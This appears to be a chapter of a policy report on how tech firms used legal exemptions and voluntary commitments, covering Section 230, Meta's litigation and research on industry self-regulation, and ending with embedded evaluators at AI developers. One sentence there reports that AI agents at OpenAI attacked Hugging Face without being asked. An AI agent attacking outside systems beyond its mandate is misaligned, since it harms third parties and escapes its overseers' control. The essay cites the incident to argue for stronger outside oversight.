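In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy moderated its message boards, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher. A federal court had earlier found CompuServe, a rival that didn't moderate, not liable. A service that tried to remove bad material was therefore worse off than one that ignored it. Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to reverse this.

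One part of it protects a site that removes material in good faith. The more important part stops courts from treating a site as the publisher of what somebody else posted. A defendant has to show that:

1. it provides or uses an online service;
2. the lawsuit would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the content; and
3. someone else created the content.

The protection doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

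Ken Zeran's case shows how far the law's protection reaches. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that mocked the victims, and listed Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that he could not sue AOL, even though AOL had known about the posts. A bookstore can be liable for a defamatory book once it knows what is in it, so the ruling gave websites more protection than bookstores have. Goldman notes that the law also favors online providers over offline publishers of identical content.

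But Section 230 doesn't cover what a site creates itself. In 2008 another appeals court ruled that a site for finding roommates could be liable for a questionnaire it had written, which made users state their sex and sexual orientation.

### Antitrust exceptions

Technology firms also benefited from the antitrust exceptions that Allensworth criticizes. She argues that they used the exceptions to keep start-ups from displacing them. She thinks the usual explanation for their dominance, that judges failed to update doctrines made for heavy industry, is only part of the reason.

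The best-known exception came in 2001. Courts usually rule that a company with market power breaks the law if it forces buyers of one product to take another, without examining most of the effects. A federal appeals court declined to apply this rule to Microsoft, which had bundled its web browser with Windows, because the court worried about deterring useful innovation in software platforms. The government would instead have had to prove that the bundling did more harm than good.

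Later cases had mixed results. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized online search and parts of the advertising market. But in November 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta had no monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. This counts against Allensworth's argument, since the market turned out to be nearly as changeable as the optimists had said.

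### The founders' letters

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors in 2004 that Google was "not a conventional company" and did not intend to become one. They said it would forgo some short-term gains to do good things for the world. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2012 that Facebook was "built to accomplish a social mission", to make the world more open and connected. He said it made money to build better services.

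Neither letter asked the government for anything. The founders of both companies were selling shares to the public, and their own shares carried ten times as many votes. The statements of purpose helped justify this arrangement, which left shareholders with little power to discipline the founders. Eisenstat and Gilman describe a similar pattern across the industry, in which being seen as "tech" raises the price investors will pay for a young company and helps keep regulators away once it is large.

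### Facebook's promises

Two months before Zuckerberg's letter, Facebook had agreed to settle FTC charges that it deceived its users. Among other things, it had made some private information public without warning and let apps collect more data than they needed. The 2011 settlement included no fine. It required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' consent before overriding their settings, and have an outside assessor review its privacy practices every two years for 20 years.

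In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken this order and imposed a $5 billion penalty, about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue. The case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data that a personality quiz had collected from roughly 87 million profiles. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible.

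When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that "nothing" would change for them. That April, an FTC official warned both companies to honor WhatsApp's privacy promises. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook to improve advertising, among other uses, and gave existing users 30 days to refuse the advertising part. Facebook had told European regulators in 2014 that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services. In 2017 they fined it €110 million after finding that its staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible. Koum had also promised that no ads would interrupt people's communication. WhatsApp introduced ads in 2025, but outside private chats, so that promise arguably held.

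Meta has come closest to binding itself with the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Meta funded the board through a trust and agreed to obey its rulings on whether particular posts should stay up, unless that would break the law. By the end of 2021, the board had received more than a million appeals from users and decided 20 cases, overruling Meta in 14. These rulings can count as voluntary restraint because Meta gave up the final decision and anyone can check whether it complied. But the board can only recommend changes to general policies, and it has no authority over how the apps are designed or what Meta earns from them.

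On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its US fact-checking program, which had run since 2016, with notes written by users. He said the fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. He also wanted to work with President-elect Donald Trump against foreign governments that were "going after American companies". When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said "probably". The Oversight Board later criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily. Zuckerberg may well have believed what he said about bias, but Meta had presented the program as a responsibility and ended it once it became a political liability.

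### The turn to asking for rules

In March 2019 Zuckerberg published an article in the *Washington Post* asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. According to Brookings' *The tragedy of tech companies*, internet providers and platforms had spent over a decade spreading the fiction that "digital is different". They persuaded Washington to leave them alone, and the states stepped in. California led on privacy, and 36 states proposed measures to replace the net neutrality rules that federal regulators had dropped. Companies that had wanted no rules then asked Congress for uniform federal rules that would preempt state ones, but opposed including strong protections.

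Uniform rules can also favor large companies. After Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that the vendor market became more concentrated and that Google lost less than its rivals. In 2021 Zuckerberg suggested that large platforms should keep Section 230's protection only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content, as Facebook already did.

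In an earlier case, the burden did fall on others. Facebook backed the 2018 exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, while many smaller sites opposed it. Craigslist responded to the new law by closing its personal ads.

This fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, except that Congress never passed the privacy law that Facebook and others requested. One reason is that lawmakers disagreed about whether it should override California's law.

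### The case for Section 230

Sites such as Wikipedia, Yelp, Reddit and YouTube publish what millions of strangers write or film, and none of them could check it all before it goes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, a review site earns $1 per review and one review in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit. If a full defense costs $100,000, lawsuits cost the site an average of $10 per review, and it would do better to delete anything critical. If a judge dismisses each case early, at a cost of $5,000, the average is 50 cents and the site can afford to host reviews.

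The writer Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that Section 230 puts liability on the person who broke the law, but that it works only because it ends cases against the site quickly. He quotes a 2008 opinion by Judge Alex Kozinski, who warned that websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

Many supporters of Section 230 reject the word "exception". The law also covers a newspaper's comment section and a person who forwards someone else's email, so it protects an activity rather than an industry. Sites are still liable for their own words. Supporters also compare sites to telephone companies, which few people think should be liable for what callers say.

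These are good points, but they don't cover Zeran's situation, where the company had been told about the posts. Supporters reply that if a complaint were enough to create liability, anyone could get a truthful post removed by complaining about it. That danger is real, but supporters who cite it are in effect admitting that websites get an exception that bookstores don't, and defending it.

### Design on trial

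Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims about its own conduct, so lawyers for young users have sued over features the companies designed, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, rather than over particular posts. The first case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

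Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to content that other people had made (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused, and Meta appealed in July. Both sides have a point. An endless feed of dull content would not addict anyone, but the same videos might do less harm if the feed came to an end. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns against cheering the result.

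On August 10 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case, the company must therefore go through the whole lawsuit before it can appeal on that ground, and more than 3,000 suits can move forward. Masnick objects that Congress wrote "no cause of action may be brought", which sounds like a bar on suing. The judges thought Congress had stated the same protection twice. Even if they are right about the text, the ruling removes much of the early relief that makes Section 230 valuable to small sites, which can't afford to litigate as Meta can.

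Most of the later test cases ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta in July, after the other companies had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. In October Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, and Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterwards. So one jury has decided that these products harmed a particular user, and its verdict is under appeal. Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. The settlements don't show whether that is true, since companies also settle to avoid the risk of a trial.

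The states have obtained much more than individuals have. In August Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion over ten years, an average of $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor may report to the state attorneys general (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Meta's chief legal officer said the plan's success depended on TikTok and YouTube doing the same. He may be right, because teenagers can switch apps, but a company that has to follow such rules also wants its competitors to follow them.

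New Mexico sued Meta separately. In March a jury ordered it to pay $375 million in a child safety case, and in August a judge added $567 million. In October another judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook's users about privacy. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that this judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook continued to make privacy promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. It also promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but did so for only two apps out of thousands.

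The state's evidence included a 2010 article in which Zuckerberg wrote that users controlled how Facebook shared their information. The judge wrote of that promise, "This was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta calls the penalty a tax on speech and says it will appeal. It also says the state never showed that any New Mexican had relied on the statements. Its objection to the amount, about $12,000 for each resident of the state, is reasonable, and an appeals court may well reduce it. Still, the state was able to use Meta's public assurances as evidence against it under ordinary consumer protection law, which applies to any business.

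### Congress and Europe

Congress has been slower. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, but the House never voted on it. In August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved a new version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". In November senators still hoped to attach online safety rules to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Other bills, none of which has passed, would repeal Section 230 after a delay to force Congress to negotiate a replacement.

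In Europe, by contrast, a site loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. Since 2023 the Digital Services Act has also required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission enforces the act and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta. In July 2026 it found provisionally that addictive design on Instagram and Facebook broke the law, and in November it told TikTok to change its feed. On December 3 the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) added a provisional finding about scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the European Union. Meta can still contest that finding. Actual penalties have been fewer. The first, in December 2025, was a €120 million fine on X, formerly Twitter.

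### Capture, choice or neglect?

Section 230 itself looks like a legislative choice. The House adopted the Cox–Wyden amendment in 1995 by 420 votes to 4. Online services supported it, but they were then a small industry that could hardly have bought nearly every vote, and lawmakers had a plausible public purpose, to let sites moderate without being punished for it. The courts made the protection broader than the words required, at least in Zeran's case. The judges were probably sincere too, as were those who made the antitrust rulings Allensworth criticizes.

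Neglect explains more of what followed. Congress passed no general privacy law, so the FTC had to police Facebook with a general ban on deceptive practices and usually could not fine a company for a first offense. The failure of the 2024 child safety bill looks more like capture, because Meta lobbied against it and it died despite winning 91 votes in the Senate. But civil liberties groups also opposed it, arguing that platforms would censor lawful speech to be safe. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is good evidence that the industry tried to weaken oversight, but only patchy evidence that its efforts were decisive. Social media firms never requested Section 230, so it is an imperfect precedent for AI companies' requests, although the law professor Zephyr Teachout has compared the two.

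### What was special, and what was not

Social media firms were right that no earlier publisher had handled so many strangers' words, and that liability for every post would have made their services impossible. But that doesn't explain why they should have had a free hand in their own conduct, such as collecting data, designing feeds and making promises about privacy. They asked for trust throughout, at first while seeking exemption from new rules and, after 2018, while asking for uniform federal rules to replace state rules.

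Social media firms got lighter treatment than offline publishers for what users posted. For their own conduct they faced the same consumer protection law as other companies, but enforcement was slow. New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 over statements going back more than a decade, and won a judgment in 2026. The companies gained a great deal from the delay. Users gained free services and a place to speak, but people harmed by posts, such as Zeran, had nobody to sue.

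The limits that cost Meta little have lasted longest. Meta still obeys the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but WhatsApp began sharing its users' phone numbers with Facebook after two and a half years, and the fact-checking program lasted eight years. The most expensive restriction Meta has accepted is its time limits for teenagers, which it agreed to in the middle of a trial.

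## Do companies that profess a mission behave better, and when has self-restraint lasted?

Researchers can compare many firms at once to test whether companies that profess a public purpose behave better than similar companies that don't, which the history of one industry can't show. Much of their evidence concerns a statement that the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published on August 19, 2019. Since 1997 the group had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. In the new statement, 181 executives promised to deliver value to all "stakeholders", including employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

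### The signatories' record

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 signatory companies with 3,961 other listed companies. Most signatories are very large, so the researchers weighted the other companies to resemble the signatories, as a group, in market value, profitability, debt and several other respects. They looked up federal penalties of more than $5,000 for 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement.

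A signatory was 21.2 percentage points more likely than its counterparts to have broken a federal rule in a given year. In the weighted sample, 54 percent had a violation, which works out to roughly 65 percent of signatories and 44 percent of the others. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 for environmental ones, and it did not narrow after the companies signed. Signatories also spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies.

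The penalty data may be skewed, because agencies choose where to inspect and a well-known company may attract more inspectors than an obscure one of the same value. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year to look for better conduct, although the results held when 2017 and 2021 were included. Even if extra inspections explained the whole gap, the signatories' conduct would be only average.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, read more than 600 documents from 128 companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose, to see whether they had treated it as a commitment. In the two years after the statement, 105 of them updated their governance guidelines, which set out whom the board serves. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple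 updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and still mentioned only the long-term interests of shareholders.

This study has no comparison group, and a company can raise wages without editing its guidelines. The companies' answers to their shareholders are stronger evidence. Shareholders of 26 signatories filed proposals about how their companies would carry out the statement. Every company opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing did not require any changes. The Business Roundtable has since campaigned to change the rules for such proposals and welcomed an executive order from President Trump on the subject.

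Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They argue that investors can learn something from a signature because an executive who signs and then behaves badly risks public shame, and that risk is greater for an insincere executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signing brings $1 million of good publicity, and that the chance of a scandal exposing the company as a hypocrite is 5 percent if it is sincere and 30 percent if it is not. If exposure costs $10 million, the expected cost is $500,000 for the sincere company and $3 million for the insincere one, so only the sincere company signs. If exposure costs $2 million, the expected costs are $100,000 and $600,000, so both sign.

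So the argument depends on how much companies lose when they are exposed. Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores, which rating agencies sell to investors. Their scores for the treatment of employees and communities later improved. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In a similar comparison, Just Capital, which ranks large companies, estimated that signatories paid a living wage to 3.2 percent more of their workers (Fortune 2022).

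Raghunandan and Rajgopal found the same high ESG scores among signatories but interpreted them differently. They had earlier found that these scores rise with how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. Penalties seem the better measure, since a company can't reduce them by disclosing more. Judged by penalties, the statement looks like empty talk.

### Writing the mission into the charter

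A public benefit corporation makes a more formal commitment to a mission. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created its version in 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it.

Public benefit corporations make only a weak legal commitment to their stated purpose. Delaware requires them to report to shareholders every two years, but they need not publish the report or have anyone check it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, and a charter amendment can remove it. Fisch and Solomon found most of the purposes they examined too vague to have legal force, and they expect listed public benefit corporations to operate much like any other listed company. The benefit corporation managers whom Rocca (2025) studied in *Benefit Corporations*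 described the accounting for public benefits as vague, inconsistent and open to cherry-picking.

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, collected the charters of all 19 public benefit corporations that had been listed by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies, and matched each with 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size and time on the market. Only four of the 19 made the public purpose harder for successors to drop by requiring more than a simple majority vote, although 13 of the other 15 protected other parts of their charters this way. The two groups' ESG scores did not differ significantly, but a study of 19 such companies could easily miss a moderate difference, and ESG scores are a poor measure of conduct.

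The largest study, *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), compares fundraising by more than 6,000 Delaware public benefit corporations with that of the state's other new companies. Within three years of founding, 11.2 percent of the benefit corporations had raised venture capital, against 5.6 percent of ordinary start-ups. Funds that advertise social goals were more likely to invest in them, and investment fell in states that barred public pension funds from considering such goals. These results show that the legal form doesn't deter investors and may attract some. The study doesn't measure whether the companies treat anyone better, and hardly any research has.

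### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's program is better evidence because researchers could measure what its factories released. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990, and few people distinguished one company from another. Nash, who studied such programs across industries, found that trade associations adopt them where the public distrusts an industry.

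The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution, so a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not done so by 2000.

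A shared reputation is a weak incentive for any single company. Suppose a company spends $1 million cleaning up a plant, which raises the value of its industry's reputation by $3 million. If 150 companies share that benefit equally, the one that paid gets back $20,000. Every company would be better off if all of them cleaned up, but each does best by letting the others do it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the program using the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

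The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. If the companies that found pollution hardest to cut were the ones that joined, the program could have helped them and still looked useless. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, the company has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant even though nothing about that plant has changed.

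By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing three or four years of progress.

That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in several versions of the analysis. In the draft's unadjusted figures, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. The method also assumes that companies don't apply what they learn from cleaning up one plant to their others, which seems doubtful. There is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care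 failed to cut pollution, but weaker evidence that it made pollution worse.

The same economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program may have worked better for accidents than for pollution because companies already had reason to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

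The industry later tightened the program. In 2002 it replaced the codes and added a security program that outsiders had to verify, and from 2005 it required every member to be independently certified. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped the program achieve its promise.

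### Does voluntary action weaken support for regulation?

A program that does little for the public may still help the industry a lot if it persuades people that a law is unnecessary. In the mathematical model in Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), a company that could be regulated adopts its own limits to keep the regulator from imposing stricter ones.

In *Does private regulation preempt public regulation*, a 2017 working paper published in a journal in 2019, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. They measured how each group responded to information about companies' voluntary programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, even the activists and officials, who should be the hardest to satisfy.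 But the programs had this effect only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

The main weakness of the experiments is that people answering questions about a program face no lobbyists, rival experts or news of an accident, so the results can't show that a voluntary program has ever stopped a law. If the finding holds outside the experiments, an industry gains more from a weak code that everyone signs than from a strict one that drives some companies away, which gives trade associations a reason to write the kind of code that King and Lenox studied.

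### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The electric companies that ran nuclear plants founded it in December 1979, after the accident that March at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first detailed account of INPO. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

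About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching operators work and checking maintenance. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its rating.

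Plant owners face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. An anonymous commenter on Devanney's newsletter, who had been through INPO inspections, wrote that INPO could threaten to withdraw a plant's certification, which would cost the company its insurance, and that it got a couple of chief executives fired. The comment is weak evidence, but a known case resembles it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticized the owner's top management, and the company's president and chairman left early the next year.

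If a company ignores INPO, INPO can also threaten to involve the NRC, which can close the company's plant. King and Lenox count two occasions on which INPO chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, one of which ended in a shutdown order.

American plants appear to have become safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. But every company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Rees makes a good case that INPO helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

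The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows the limits of this oversight. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years when, in March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

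INPO also had unusual members. In 1979 most were electric companies with exclusive territories, so they had few commercial secrets to keep from one another and could usually recover the cost of safety work from customers. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies compete with one another. It also thought the industry's main trade association was unsuitable because it was a lobbying group. The same objection applies to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation.

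### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry received special treatment long before it began to inspect itself. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and manufacturers and electric companies told Congress they would not build reactors if they faced unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million.

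Congress has since renewed the law several times and moved the cost to the industry. As of 2024, each site had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner has to pay up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to compensate the victims. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, including the work on the plant itself.

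The law reduces the incentive to prevent the very worst accidents, because the public would bear most of the loss. But a company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a strong reason to want INPO to be strict with the others. In the chemical example above, a company gets back $20,000 for its million and doesn't have to pay for a competitor's spill. INPO's success depended on a regulator that could close plants and a statute that made the companies pay for one another's accidents, so it is not an example of an industry restraining itself for nothing in return, or of self-restraint replacing the law.

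### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that they could cut genes from one organism and insert them into bacteria that would copy them, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford and including Boyer and Cohen, asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

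No one is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the pause with a graded system, in which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned this system into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to set up committees to review the work, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal grants.

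The pause was real restraint, since Boyer and Cohen were asking for limits on their own invention. But it lasted only about seven months, and nobody had a product to sell in 1974. Commercial pressure came later. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the insulin gene, had used genetic material the NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

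The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and in 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that would have bound them. Scientists lobbied against the bills, partly because new evidence suggested the risks were smaller than they had feared, and none passed. The NIH began to relax its guidelines soon afterwards. This may be an example of the effect Malhotra and colleagues describe, in which voluntary limits weaken the demand for law. If so, the lack of a law probably did little harm, because decades of work have not produced the epidemic people feared.

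### The conditions for lasting restraint

King lists three features that effective programs share: an outside threat, impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Responsible Care had the first and third from the start, as the public distrusted the industry and the association held thousands of meetings, but it lacked impartial checks.

| Program | Who checked compliance | Penalty for breaking the limits | Result |
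|---|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody | Bad publicity | No fall in violations relative to other companies |
| Responsible Care, before 2002 | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere; fewer accidents |
| INPO | Its own staff and visitors from other plants | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives, action by the NRC | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
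| Recombinant DNA pause and guidelines | Colleagues, university committees and the NIH | Loss of grants | Scientists kept to the pause; the NIH later relaxed the rules |

The clearest difference is that the nuclear plants and DNA experiments were checked by people other than those running them, and someone with power over the operators' or researchers' money or licenses could act on the findings. The Defense Industry Initiative and the first safety policies of AI developers mostly left companies to judge their own compliance.

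The limits were also specific. An operator asleep in the control room has broken a rule, and so has a scientist who uses uncertified material, but nobody can say at what point a company has stopped delivering value to all its stakeholders. Nearly everyone took part, so those who held back lost little to those who didn't. Keeping the limits also took fairly little sacrifice, since a well-run reactor earns more and the biologists lost months rather than years. That makes both cases weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, which has to involve some sacrifice.

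This list fits the cases, but so would others. Its five conditions (outside checks, penalties, specific limits, full participation and low cost) can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers four programs. The two successes had all five, so they can't show which ones mattered, and one of them involved hardly any companies. Responsible Care's accident record doesn't fit the list well, because members seem to have had fewer accidents although nobody outside checked them. Low cost may therefore matter more than the rest, in which case a company's promises are least reliable when keeping them is expensive.

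## What happens when inspectors work inside the company, or the company inspects itself?

Nuclear operators and DNA researchers kept to their limits while outsiders checked them and someone could act on the results. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, committed the company to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei named banking as the precedent, because regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees.

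There is a good technical reason to put evaluators inside the company. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, after the company had made most of its decisions about it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

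### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency that licenses national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest of these banks all year. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks' parent companies, has used similar teams. Examiners read loan files and internal audits and question managers. The law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and put its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them can go to prison for up to five years.

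Examiners usually raise a problem privately and give the bank time to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the agency can order changes, fine the bank, remove executives or ban them from the industry. Banks pay for their own supervision, but the fees go to the agency and a bank can't choose its examiners. A bank can sometimes choose its agency, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it changed its charter and got a more lenient regulator.

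Examiners may also hope to work for the bank. In 2002 the official who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there, and Senate investigators later found that Riggs had handled money for foreign dictators. Congress responded in 2004 by making senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they had supervised.

Supervision of this kind seems to restrain banks. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened after the regulator of savings and loan associations moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and most of its staff left. Examinations in the district dropped sharply, for reasons unrelated to the lenders. Those lenders then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

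### What Beim found at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly employees. His report concluded that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and followed up less forcefully on those they found. It also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their conclusions. One employee said that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

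Examiners who worked inside a bank relied on its managers for information, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms. Evaluators at an AI developer would have the same reason. Beim's evidence was thin. People explaining a disaster afterward may blame the office culture, and he did not compare on-site examiners with others. He also described no deliberate effort by the banks to influence examiners, so his findings fit Kwak's idea of cultural capture better than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

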